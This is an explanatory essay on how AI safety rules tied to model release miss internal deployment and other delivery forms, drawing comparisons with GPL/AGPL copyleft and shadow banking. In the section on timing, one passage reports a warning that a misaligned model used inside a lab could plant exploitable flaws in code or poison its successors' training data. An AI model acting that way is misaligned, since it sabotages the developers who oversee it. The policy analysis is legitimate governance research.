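# How AI safety rules tied to model release fall behind when delivery changes

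## What triggers an AI rule, and how models reach users

Most laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) start to apply to a model only when a particular event occurs, such as when its developer puts it on the market, gives outsiders access to it or sends it abroad. The event or fact that makes a legal duty apply is the rule's trigger. Triggers like these depend on how firms supply their products, which changes quickly in AI.

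A company that has just trained a model to be good at finding security flaws in software could publish the model as a file for anyone to download, keep it on its own servers and let customers query it over the internet, or, without announcing it, have its own engineers use it to write code and run experiments. The model is equally good at finding flaws in all three cases. A rule about publishing model files would cover only the download, while a rule about offering models to outsiders would cover both the download and the online service. Neither rule would cover use by the company's engineers, who may well have the least restricted version of the model.

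Developers do all of these things, sometimes at once. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright in the AI supply chain, describes how Stability AI offers its image generator Stable Diffusion for download and also runs it behind a web application called DreamStudio. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff at the AI developer Anthropic were making heavy use of an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and data generation. The model appeared to be more powerful than anything the company sold.

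### Why lawmakers pick events they can see

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list what a public launch produces: user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. All of these reach a regulator whether or not the developer cooperates, and use inside the firm produces none of them. Kwon and Casper trace the preference for market entry as a trigger to product regulation, which assumes that a firm finishes developing a product before deploying it and that the danger comes from customers' use. Both assumptions are roughly right for a product such as a kettle.

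A regulator may need to know how capable a firm's models are and what they do day to day before it can tell whether a law covers the firm. Often it cannot compel the firm to share that information until it has established that the law applies. Tying the law to a model's launch avoids this problem, but it is not the only way to do so. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and to drug companies, which submit trial protocols before testing begins.

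Release therefore serves as an observable proxy for the risk that lawmakers care about. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, remark that the law routinely uses proxies and that this is not an objection in itself. But the proxy has to track the risk. Release is a good point for duties to begin if most of the danger arises when outsiders get access to a model, but not if much of it arises earlier or by another route.

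A rule's trigger helps set the regulatory perimeter, the line between the firms, products or activities that the rule covers and those it does not. Some firms deliberately move outside the perimeter by using a legal form with lighter duties to get the same economic result, which is called regulatory arbitrage. Others move outside it for reasons unrelated to the law. For example, a developer may keep its model on its own servers so that it can charge for each use and watch for abuse.

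### Weights, APIs and the forms of delivery

AI delivery models, the ways a product reaches its users, differ mainly in who holds the weights. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection between units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts the weights during training when the model makes mistakes. The finished weights capture what the model has learned and form a very large file. Anyone with that file, the model's architecture and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Copying the file costs almost nothing, although developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

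When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model becomes open-weight and the developer cannot reverse the release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models come with "no undo button". Hosting websites can delete the file, which stops casual users, but a determined user will find another copy. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If the developer fixes a flaw, it cannot make anyone install the fix. Licence terms seem to be a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

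With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and only text, images or other data travel to and from the user. A person types into an app, or a customer's program sends requests through an application programming interface (API), a standard format for exchanging requests and responses between programs. The provider charges by the amount of data processed. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. Every request passes through machines run by the provider or its partner, so whoever runs them can filter the request, refuse it or close the account.

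Whole countries can lose access this way. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by disabling both worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Customers had them back by 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). Anthropic could not have disabled copies that users had already downloaded to their own computers.

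Hosting a model can, however, involve more than one company. Customers can reach Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms as well as through Anthropic itself. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a further division, in which data for detecting misuse is stored in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. One firm may then make the model, another run it and a third keep the records, which complicates any rule written for a single "provider".

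Some developers give selected partners more access to a model's capabilities than they give the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that divert some queries to a weaker model, and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with some of those safeguards lifted. A trigger that depends only on the model treats both versions alike, even though their users can do quite different things with them.

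A model can also reach people inside another firm's product. That firm may call the model through an API or run a downloaded copy. It may also add an agent wrapper, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop so it can act over several steps. The end user deals with that firm and may never learn whose model the product uses.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the firm that developed it, without offering it to outsiders. Researchers disagree about the last condition. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) drops it and includes any model that does privileged work in a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also use the model. Charnock and colleagues worry that the narrower definition leaves out models that do safety-critical work in-house and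 are also on sale. Anthropic's staff, for example, use Mythos 5 heavily, according to Axios. The internal version of a model may also be riskier than the public one. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and in-house systems with permission to change code or launch training runs.

| Delivery model | What changes hands | Who holds the weights | Can the developer withdraw access later? |
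|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | A complete copy of the weights | Everyone who downloads them | No |
| Hosted access | Requests and answers | The developer, or a cloud company that runs the model for it | Yes, for one account or for all |
| Access for selected partners | Requests and answers, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Usually the developer or its cloud company | Yes, unless the partner received a copy |
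| Inside another firm's product | The product, with the model's answers in it | The developer if the product uses an API; the product's maker if it runs a copy | Only if the product uses an API |
| Internal deployment | Nothing leaves the firm | The developer | Outsiders have none; the firm can switch the model off |

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has seven, including API access that lets customers fine-tune the provider's model. For most legal purposes, these finer divisions matter less than whether the provider hands over the model's weights.

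### Training compute as a threshold

A delivery event determines when a duty starts. Lawmakers also have to decide which models are worth regulating, and they have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Third Way, a US think tank, compares measuring it to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as one multiplication.

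A training-compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations is among the most advanced. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26, ten times as many. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) places such thresholds in a long tradition. US labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine AI governance frameworks, shows that state AI bills often add a revenue or cost threshold to the compute threshold.

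A major advantage of compute over other triggers is that developers can estimate it before training starts. Test results require a model to test, and user numbers are available only after people start using it. A duty triggered by compute alone can therefore begin before the model is delivered, and it applies however the model later reaches users.

A threshold on training compute can miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations, yet it beat many larger frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models of this type also improve when given more computing power during use, which a training threshold does not count. So even a rule that does not depend on how models are delivered can still depend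 on how developers build them in a given year.

### How a rule misses

An AI rule can fail because its trigger never occurs, its trigger occurs after the harm, or it places the duty on a firm that does not control the risk.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill in the US Senate, includes a prohibition triggered by deployment, which may never occur. The bill prohibits developers that do not comply from deploying a system, and it defines deployment as releasing the system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that the prohibition does not apply to a system that stays in-house. The bill also requires developers to hand over code and weights on request, whether or not they deploy, but an official has to know that a system exists before requesting them.

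Sometimes the form of delivery alone determines whether a rule applies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products. An AI agent offered purely as a web service may fall outside it, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), unless the agent is also part of distributable software or connected hardware. According to the same paper, cloud-based agents will probably come overwhelmingly under EU data-protection and online-platform law, so a firm that moves to the cloud exchanges one set of legal duties for another.

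Rules can assign duties to the wrong firm when several firms stand between the weights and the user. Suppose a small company sells medical software built on a hosted model. It knows its customers but cannot inspect the weights or retrain the model. The developer can do both but may not know that doctors rely on the answers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that an unclear boundary between a model and the system around it leads to misallocated obligations, duplicated compliance work and gaps in enforcement. The paper accepts shifts of responsibility as long as an identifiable party bears each obligation. That seems right, provided that party can do what the law demands.

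How late a rule takes effect depends heavily on how the model is delivered. A duty to withdraw a model once a serious danger comes to light works tolerably for a hosted service but hardly at all for published weights. Internal deployment raises a different timing problem, because harm may occur before there is anything to launch. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model used inside a lab could insert exploitable flaws into code or poison its successors' training data. A review at market entry would come too late to prevent this damage and might not detect it.

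### The claim and what counts against it

Together, these mechanisms suggest that safety rules tied to one form of delivery stop applying when developers switch to another, even though the risk remains. This pattern may not hold in every case. The European Commission, for example, interprets the AI Act's market trigger to include API access and even some internal use, so an example supports the claim only if it shows that a rule actually lapsed.

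Anyone who claims that a rule has fallen behind must also show that lawmakers didn't intend the gap, because they leave some things out on purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission says openly that it wants to spare the great majority of developers who build on existing models, so the exemption is deliberate, even if some may think it too generous. The intent is less clear for internal deployment, where Kwon and Casper leave open whether the light coverage reflects sensible priorities or was inherited by accident.

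The other difficulty is that a rule written to close a gap can cover too much. A rule on internal use must separate a lab's routine experiments from the systems it relies on, and a poorly drawn distinction would burden research that endangers no one. Compute thresholds have a similar problem because, as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. According to Kwon and Casper, triggers based on what a system does are well targeted but depend on reports that regulators cannot easily check, while mechanical thresholds are easy to check but may cover the wrong things.

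Two older cases are useful comparisons. The main duty in the GNU General Public License, a software licence, applies when someone hands over a copy of the software, so a company that only runs the software as an online service never triggers it. Bank regulation shows what can happen when firms that are not legally banks take up banking.

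## The GNU General Public License and software run as a network service

The GNU General Public License (GPL) is a software licence from the Free Software Foundation (FSF), a US non-profit that Richard Stallman founded in 1985. It lets anyone run, change and pass on a program, but whoever passes it on must also provide the source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, under the same terms. This condition, called copyleft, is meant to keep software open to the people who use it. It is unrelated to safety, but like a rule about publishing model weights, it applies only when someone passes on a copy.

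### How copyleft works

The GPL relies on copyright law, under which nobody may copy, modify or distribute a program without the copyright holder's permission. The licence grants that permission on conditions. Version 2 dates from June 1991. Under section 5 of the text in SPDX's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only*, nobody has to accept the licence, but nothing else gives them the right to modify or distribute the program, so anyone who does either has accepted the terms. Anyone who distributes the program without meeting the conditions loses the licence and infringes copyright.

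The GPL's two main conditions apply only when a work is distributed. Under section 2(b), anyone who distributes or publishes a work containing GPL code must license the whole work, free of charge, to all third parties under the GPL. Under section 3, anyone who distributes a program in executable form, which computers can run but people can hardly read, must also supply the source code or, in most cases, include a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it at cost. Section 0 does not restrict running the program, and the licence covers the program's output only if it contains part of the program itself.

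Suppose a firm takes a GPL program for cataloguing photographs, adds face recognition and sells copies on disc. It may charge any price, but every buyer is entitled to the source code, including the code for face recognition, and may give it to a friend or a competitor. The program's original author can then get the code from a buyer and add the feature to the next version.

A few years later the firm stops selling discs and runs the program on its own server. Customers upload their photographs through a web page and get albums back. The program does the same job for the same people, but they no longer receive a copy of it, so the firm doesn't have to give anyone the source code for improvements it makes from then on. It must still honor its written offers to earlier buyers, but only for the versions they bought. If the web page sends some of the GPL code to run in the customer's browser,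 however, the customer has received a copy of that part.

RedMonk, a firm of software analysts, pointed out in *AGPL* (2009) that the GPL required Red Hat, Novell and other distributors of the Linux operating system to share their changes with competitors, but not Amazon and Google, which ran modified GPL software on their own machines. In September 2007 lawyers close to the FSF sued a small company, Monsoon Multimedia, for distributing a GPL program without making the source available. The settlement required Monsoon to appoint a compliance officer. In a 2008 article hostile to the FSF, Francis Buono and McLean Sieverding of the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher contrast Monsoon with Google, which had built a business worth billions on GPL code without having to share its source code.

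### The Affero licence and version 3

Henry Poole of the company Affero urged the FSF in 2002 to close this gap, then known as the "application service provider loophole", according to Southern California Linux Expo's *The Affero GPLv3* (2013), the abstract of a talk by former FSF executive director Bradley Kuhn. Application service providers were firms that rented out software over a network. Kuhn's own suggestion drew on the quine, a program that prints its own source code. If a web program could give its source to visitors, a licence could forbid anyone to remove that feature.

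The FSF let Affero publish a modified GPL along these lines in March 2002. Section 2(d), in SPDX's *Affero General Public License v1.0*, applies to a program that is intended for use over a network and already lets its users request the complete source code. Anyone who modifies such a program must keep that feature and offer to send all users of the new version its source immediately by HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The duty thus depended on the original author having built the feature, and on a particular technology. Affero evidently expected the arrangement to be temporary, since section 9 let people move modified versions to GPL version 3 if that licence turned out to contain substantially equivalent terms.

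The Free Software Foundation (FSF) had meant version 3 of the GPL to cover software run as a network service, but the final licence did not. The second draft contained an optional clause, 7(b)(4), that let authors require source code to remain available when others ran the program as a network service. In *GPLv3 and Software as a Service*, published on the FSF's website, Smith (2007) explained why the foundation had dropped the clause. Smith supported its aim but thought it clumsy, because it obliged people to maintain particular mechanisms for delivering source, even though someone might adapt the program to use a protocol such as DNS, which does not really support delivering files. The clause also risked making the GPL compatible with licences with onerous terms. The FSF decided to put the requirement in a separate licence, the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), and let authors combine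 code under the two licences. Smith added that firms that disliked the requirement could "just blacklist the AGPL".

Buono and Sieverding suspected another motive. They thought the FSF most likely needed Google and other powerful users to support the rest of version 3. They offered no direct evidence of a bargain, but they quoted Eben Moglen, who ran the FSF's legal arm, telling Google staff that he saw no sign of a near-term desire to restrict providers of hosted software. An article from the software company Synopsys gives a milder account, in which one camp wanted to close the gap and another preferred to keep the familiar licensing model.

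Version 3, which the FSF released on 29 June 2007, made the old position explicit. It replaced "distribute" with two defined terms. To "propagate" a program is to do anything with it that would infringe copyright without permission, except running it or modifying a private copy. To "convey" it is to propagate it in a way that lets other people make or receive copies. The same definitions appear in the Open Source Initiative's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3*, along with a sentence stating that mere interaction with a user over a network, with no transfer of a copy, "is not conveying". The duty to share source applies to conveying. A firm may also load its modified program onto a hosting company's machines without releasing its changes, if the host runs the program exclusively on the firm's behalf.

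Hosted software was hardly an issue in 1991, and nothing suggests that the drafters considered it. By 2007 they knew that the wording didn't cover it, and they chose to leave it out of the main licence.

### What section 13 covers

The separate licence appeared in November 2007 as the GNU Affero General Public License version 3, or AGPL. Mitchell's *Reading AGPL*, a lawyer's guide for first-time readers, describes it as GPL version 3 with a new name, a revised preamble and one added paragraph in section 13. That paragraph requires anyone who modifies the program to make their version prominently offer its source code, free of charge, to all users who interact with it remotely over a network. The photograph firm would now have to offer its website's customers the code for face recognition.

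The preamble describes a requirement on "the operator of a network server", but the operative paragraph applies to anyone who modifies the program, if the modified version supports remote interaction, whether or not they run a server. Kyle Mitchell works through the consequences.

Section 13 does not require a firm that hosts an unmodified AGPL program to offer its users the source code. The drafters again relied on the quine, a program that can output its own source. If a program comes with a link for downloading its source, a firm that removes the link has modified the program and must therefore offer users the source. But if the original developers never included such a link, users of the unmodified service may be unable to find out which program it runs, let alone which version.

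The person who modifies the program may also be different from the person who runs it. Suppose a contractor adds a feature to an AGPL blogging program and gives the result, with its source, to a client who puts it online. The client can argue that it modified nothing. The program's maintainer could appeal to the purpose stated in the preamble, but Mitchell expects a court to consider the preamble only if it finds section 13 unclear. Mitchell thinks the court might well find that section clear.

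Synopsys' article considers software that users never interact with directly, such as an AGPL operating system or programming language that supports a web application. Visitors' contact with these layers is probably too indirect to count as interaction under section 13. One argument for closing the gap was that companies with huge server farms did not have to share their changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. But the kernel is not licensed under the AGPL, and section 13 might not cover such changes even if it were.

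The duty is also owed only to people who interact with the program. If only a firm's own staff use its modified version, the firm does not have to give the public the source code. Even a firm with outside users does not have to send its changes to the program's maintainers.

Mitchell, who did not take part in the drafting, suspects that the FSF's principles kept it from simply imposing the duty on whoever operates a server. The first of the FSF's "four freedoms" is the freedom to run a program for any purpose, and the foundation disliked the idea that copyright owners could regulate use. It also wanted its licences to rest on copyright rather than contract. Copyright gives owners clear control over modification, so the drafters attached the duty to modification, even though they were concerned with operating a service.

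### MongoDB writes a broader trigger

MongoDB licensed its database under the AGPL but decided that section 13 was too weak. Its *Server Side Public License FAQ* says that large cloud vendors capture the value of successful open source projects and contribute nothing back, and that some had begun to test the AGPL's boundaries. MongoDB says it had invested over $300 million in research and development over a decade. It wrote a new licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL), instead of suing, and applied it to versions of its database released from 16 October 2018.

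Section 13 of the SSPL applies to anyone who makes the functionality of the program, modified or not, available to third parties as a service. That includes letting outsiders interact with it over a network and offering a service whose value comes entirely or primarily from the program. Inside Global Tech's *Understanding MongoDB's New Copyleft Open Source License* (2018) noted that the user no longer has to interact directly with the software for the section to apply. The new licence also requires the provider to release far more source code, covering the program and everything the provider uses to run the service, including software for management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting, so that a user could run the service independently.

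| Licence | What triggers the duty to share source | Does it cover a modified program run as a website? | Does it cover an unmodified one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL version 2 (1991) | Distributing a copy | No | No |
| Affero GPL version 1 (2002) | Distributing a copy, or modifying a network program that already offers its source | Only if the program came with that feature | No |
| GPL version 3 (2007) | Conveying a copy | No | No |
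| AGPL version 3 (2007) | Conveying a copy, or modifying a program that users reach over a network | Yes | No |
| SSPL version 1 (2018) | Conveying a copy, or offering the program's functionality as a service | Yes, along with the software used to run the service | Yes, on the same terms |

MongoDB submitted the SSPL to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that decides which licences count as open source. Reviewers doubted that anyone could comply, because a modern service usually includes some code that the provider has no right to release under the SSPL, either because it is proprietary or because its open source licence has incompatible terms. In *Approval*, Fontana (2018) circulated MongoDB's second version to the OSI's licence-review mailing list. This version excluded standard system components and let providers use other approved licences for code that they could not relicense.

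The reviewers were also uncertain what counted as offering the program "as a service". Most websites use a database, and MongoDB did not intend the requirement to cover every shop that stored its orders in one. In February 2019 it proposed applying the requirement only to services that had the same primary purpose or features as the licensed program, or whose software drew its value primarily from that program. Eliot Horowitz, MongoDB's co-founder, had already conceded in *Approval* that no wording could be general enough for other people's software and still remove all doubt about what software as a service is.

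The narrower trigger did not satisfy Bruce Perens, who had helped to found the OSI. Perens (2019), in *Approval*, objected that the licence still restricted entirely separate programs that a provider merely used alongside the database, contrary to the ninth point of the Open Source Definition. He also thought it violated the sixth point by discriminating against a field of endeavour, the business of offering the software as a service. He did not see how MongoDB could fix the second problem without giving up the licence's purpose. MongoDB withdrew the submission on 9 March for lack of community consensus but kept the licence (Horowitz, 2019, in *Approval*).

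Red Hat, an important distributor, had already dropped MongoDB over the SSPL in January, according to Packt Hub's *MongoDB withdraws controversial Server Side Public License* (2019). Zaitsev (2018), in *Percona Statement on MongoDB Community Server License Change*, warned that many organisations had approved the AGPL but not the SSPL, and that their engineers could not install patches during the weeks their lawyers spent reviewing the new licence.

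### Elastic and Redis change course

Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, adopted the SSPL in January 2021 to stop Amazon from selling Elasticsearch as a managed service. The OSI's board responded with *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*, which argued that Elastic had a business model open source licences were never designed to serve, and that the episode revealed no gap in those licences. Mitchell (2021), in *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong*, criticised the statement the next day.

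The board had a point about Elastic. Elasticsearch had previously used the Apache licence, which is permissive, meaning people could keep their changes private even if they sold copies. Redis, a fast database that many websites use, also had a permissive licence until March 2024, when its owner moved to the SSPL. Neither company had imposed a copyleft duty, so neither had lost one through hosting. They objected to competition from hosting companies, and only MongoDB's case directly tests whether a copyleft trigger had stopped working.

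Amazon responded to Elastic's change by creating OpenSearch, a fork (a separate continuation) of Elasticsearch, in April 2021. Redis also faced a fork, Valkey, within its first year under the SSPL. By May 2025, Valkey had more than 700 contributors and the backing of Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source*.

Both companies then turned to the AGPL. In August 2024 Elastic announced that it would add the AGPL as an option beside the SSPL and its own licence, so that it could call its software open source again. Redis announced a similar step for Redis 8 on 1 May 2025, in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (Trollope, 2025). Rowan Trollope, the company's chief executive, said the SSPL had served its purpose because the big cloud companies now maintained their own fork, according to heise online's *Redis*. However, Redis's creator,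 Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, wrote that the SSPL had in practice failed to win the community's acceptance. He later added that the main advantage of the AGPL was that people understood it.

These reversals are better evidence of which license terms people will accept than of how well the terms were drafted. The SSPL's trigger covered hosting, but the largest hosting companies chose to maintain a fork rather than comply. The AGPL returned as a compromise that outsiders would tolerate, and all the limits of its section 13 remained.

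### Who adopts the AGPL, and who avoids it

Few projects chose the AGPL at first. RedMonk cited April 2009 counts from Ohloh, a directory of open source projects, which listed 102,645 projects under the GPL and 1,189 under GPL version 3, against 110 under the AGPL and 49 under AGPL version 3, or between one and two AGPL projects for every thousand GPL ones. Four years later, Kuhn's abstract still described slow growth in interest. The licence's most common users were companies that Kuhn thought were corrupting its purpose by offering a program under the AGPL and selling a proprietary licence to customers who wanted to avoid its conditions. Synopsys' article, which says "the scariest license wins" in this business, describes the same practice.

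Elastic and Redis adopted the AGPL more recently, but two well-known products do not show how common the licence has become. Both companies also offer their software under other licences, so a customer who dislikes section 13 can choose different terms.

According to Synopsys' article, written about a decade after version 3 appeared, most companies promptly put the AGPL on a "never approved" list. Like the GPL, the internal checks that companies had built in the early 2000s centered on distribution, so software they ran only on their own servers received little or no review. Accepting the AGPL would have meant rebuilding those checks, and banning it was easier. The article calls the ban unwise even for the firms themselves, because a customer with security or data-location requirements may suddenly ask for a copy to install.

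While MongoDB still used the AGPL, it supplied connectors under a permissive licence and published guidance that applications using them would not be subject to copyleft. Many companies that had banned the AGPL then changed their policy to "never use AGPL except for MongoDB". Google refused for a time to host AGPL projects on its public code site, citing the licence's very small market share, according to Buono and Sieverding, though such refusals help keep that share small.

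### Did copyleft fail?

Kuhn does not consider the original omission a drafting error, or even a real loophole, because the issue was not relevant in 1991. But he argues in the same abstract that, in an age of online applications, the gap effectively turns the GPL into a permissive licence. The two positions are compatible because a rule can be well drafted for its time and still lose most of its effect later.

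RedMonk disputed how much had been lost. Operating systems and browsers still reached people as copies in 2009, so the GPL still covered a great deal of software. Google had also voluntarily published its changes to the database MySQL and made 965 contributions to the Linux kernel over a run of releases, fewer than IBM or Red Hat but more than HP. RedMonk admitted that nobody outside Google could tell what it held back, which seriously weakens its argument. Google's contributions do show that firms can continue a practice after the legal duty to follow it ends, at least where they have their own reasons to continue.

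Michaela Macdonald, in *Open Source Licensing in the Networked Era*, a 2013 law journal article, called the AGPL's attempt to repair copyleft futile. Macdonald argued that most businesses want reliable software and have little interest in modifying it, and that a cloud service's data and architecture are often what lock customers in, so open interfaces would help them more than source code. The GNU Project, which Stallman began, reaches a related conclusion from very different premises in *Why the Affero GPL*. It objects to any service that does a user's own computing on someone else's server, because the user loses control of that computing. Having the source code does not restore control over what the server does, or reveal what other programs on it may be doing with the user's data. The GNU Project sees no licence condition that could correct this wrong, and advises people to refuse such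 services.

The same page still recommends the AGPL for a more modest purpose. If a developer improves a server program but never releases copies, the original author will never see the improvements, and section 13 is meant to prevent that.

In 2003, contributors to a mailing list of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, were already debating whether visitors to a website have any claim to its source code. In *Should the ASP loophole be fixed?*, David Turner defended the principle that people should be able to get the source code of applications they use. His opponent asked what "use" meant. Someone who searches with Google causes its software to respond, but the robot that gathered the pages did most of the processing beforehand, and the opponent asked whether that person was a user of the robot. People also give instructions to cash machines and telephone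 menus, and few expect the source code. The opponent proposed instead that anyone who possesses a copy of a program should be entitled to its source code, whether or not they use the program.

If copyleft exists to serve people who have a copy of a program, the GPL did not fail when software moved to servers, because a website's visitors never had a copy. If it exists to return improvements to the community, as the AGPL's preamble suggests, the GPL did fail in part. The second purpose seems closer to why Poole, Kuhn and others wanted a change. The failure was only partial because the duty to share source code still applied to distributed programs, though no longer to hosted ones. Outsiders could not measure how much was lost.

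### Where the comparison with law breaks down

A copyleft licence covers a program only if the author chooses it, and a firm that finds the terms too strict can often use other software. The adoption figures are therefore weak evidence of how a statute with the AGPL's trigger would fare, since companies could not avoid a statute by putting it on a "never approved" list. A legislature also has powers that the FSF lacked or declined to use. It can regulate the operation of a service directly, without having to treat operation as a kind of modification. It can also give officials the power to inspect, whereas a copyright holder usually has to detect a breach on someone else's server from the outside and then hire a lawyer.

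A licence is also harder to amend than legislation. Under section 9 of SPDX's text of GPL version 2, the FSF may publish new versions, but they apply to an existing program only if its author specified "any later version" or no version at all. Even then, recipients can keep to the older terms if the newer ones are stricter. Code released under version 2 alone stays under that version unless its copyright holders agree to relicense it. MongoDB could not withdraw the AGPL from versions of its database released before 16 October 2018, and the permissive terms on earlier releases of Elasticsearch and Redis allowed others to fork them. A legislature can change the duties on existing products from a date it chooses, although it may exempt those already in use.

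## Bank regulation and the growth of shadow banking

Bank regulators have the powers that the Free Software Foundation lacked, but much of what banks do still moved outside the rules for banks. The result is usually called shadow banking, which means funding long-term assets with short-term debt, as banks do, but outside those rules.

Definitions of shadow banking vary. Schwarcz (2012), in *Regulating Shadow Banking*, traces the term to the investment manager Paul McCulley, who used it for the "alphabet soup" of vehicles that hold investments bought with borrowed money. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, later applied it to any intermediary that does a bank's work without access to central bank loans or public guarantees. Schwarcz uses it more broadly, for any financial service a non-bank provides. Estimates of its size also vary. A Federal Reserve staff report gave nearly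 $20 trillion for March 2008, and a news report gave $60 trillion for December 2011.

### Why banks have rules of their own

A bank takes money that customers may withdraw at any time and lends most of it out for years. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and $5 billion from its owners, and it keeps $10 billion in cash and lends out the other $95 billion. In an ordinary week, new deposits roughly offset withdrawals. But if a rumour leads depositors to demand $60 billion at once, the bank has to raise $50 billion by selling loans quickly. At a 10 percent discount, it must sell about $55.6 billion of loans, and the $5.6 billion loss wipes out the owners' money. The bank can then no longer repay all its remaining depositors. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw early, even if every borrower would have repaid on time.

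US law protects banks against runs and imposes duties on them in return. Federal deposit insurance, which dates from 1933, removes most small depositors' reason to run, and the Fed lends to sound banks that are short of cash. Banks must pay insurance premiums, allow inspections by examiners and fund a minimum share of their assets with capital. Capital is the owners' money, which the bank does not have to repay, so it absorbs losses before depositors do.

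Bank regulation applies to firms in particular legal forms. The Banking Act of 1933 made it a crime to take "deposits" without submitting to examination as a bank. From 1970, the Bank Holding Company Act, which limits who may own a bank, defined a bank as an institution that both accepted demand deposits and made commercial loans. A firm that did only one of these, which lawyers called a "nonbank bank", was not a bank under that Act, so a retailer or a stockbroker could own it. The Fed tried to cover these firms by interpreting both parts of the definition more broadly, but in 1986 the Supreme Court held, in a case about Dimension Financial Corporation, that only Congress could rewrite the statute. Congress did so the next year by counting almost any institution with federal deposit insurance as a bank, though it let existing nonbank banks continue under restrictions.

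Bank regulation used deposits as a proxy for debt that creditors can run on, much as AI safety rules use a model's release as a proxy for its risks. Deposits were a good proxy in 1933, when most people who wanted a safe place to keep money they could withdraw at any time had to use a bank.

### Interest ceilings and money market funds

The 1933 Act also forbade banks to pay interest on demand deposits and let the Fed cap the rates on savings accounts, which it did in Regulation Q. Lawmakers feared that banks competing for deposits would pay too much and then take risks to cover the cost. The caps mattered little while market interest rates stayed below them, but in the 1970s inflation drove market rates far above them. In 1981 a commercial bank could pay at most 5.25 percent on an ordinary savings account, while Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, at times yielded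 more than 15 percent. Rich savers could buy the bills directly, but the Treasury's $10,000 minimum was too high for many others.

Bruce Bent and Henry Brown had founded the first money market fund, the Reserve Fund, in 1971. Such a fund pools its customers' money, buys short-term debt from governments, banks and companies, and passes on the interest after taking a fee. A customer with $2,000 could earn more than twice what a bank was allowed to pay, withdraw the money on any day and often write cheques on the account. Legally, however, the customer owned shares in an investment company, and the fund aimed to keep each share worth $1. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated the fund under a 1940 statute. Regulation Q, bank capital requirements and deposit insurance did not apply to it.

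Money market funds held less than $5 billion in 1977 and more than $200 billion in 1982. For a few months in 1980 the Fed used emergency credit powers to make the funds set aside 15 percent of any new money, which shows that the government could regulate them. But Congress mostly responded by removing savers' reason to leave banks. A 1980 law phased out the caps on savings rates over six years, and from the end of 1982 banks could offer an insured account that competed directly with the funds.

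The funds shrank in 1983, as one would expect if savers had joined them to escape the ceiling. They then grew again, and by 2008 they held more than $3 trillion. Regulation Q explains their origin much better than their later size. Few people miss the interest ceilings, which had come to penalise small savers. The loss of safeguards was more serious, because trillions of dollars now sat in accounts that customers treated like deposits but that had no insurance or capital behind them.

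### How a conduit cut the capital for the same loans

Money market funds needed safe short-term debt to buy, and banks supplied it through conduits, which reduced the banks' own capital requirements. A conduit is a company that exists only to hold financial assets. Its sponsor, usually a large bank, sets it up to buy loans and securities that typically last three to five years. The conduit pays for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that usually falls due within 30 days, and repays the old paper by selling new paper. Like a bank, it funds longer-term assets with short-term debt, but its main lenders include money market funds instead of depositors.

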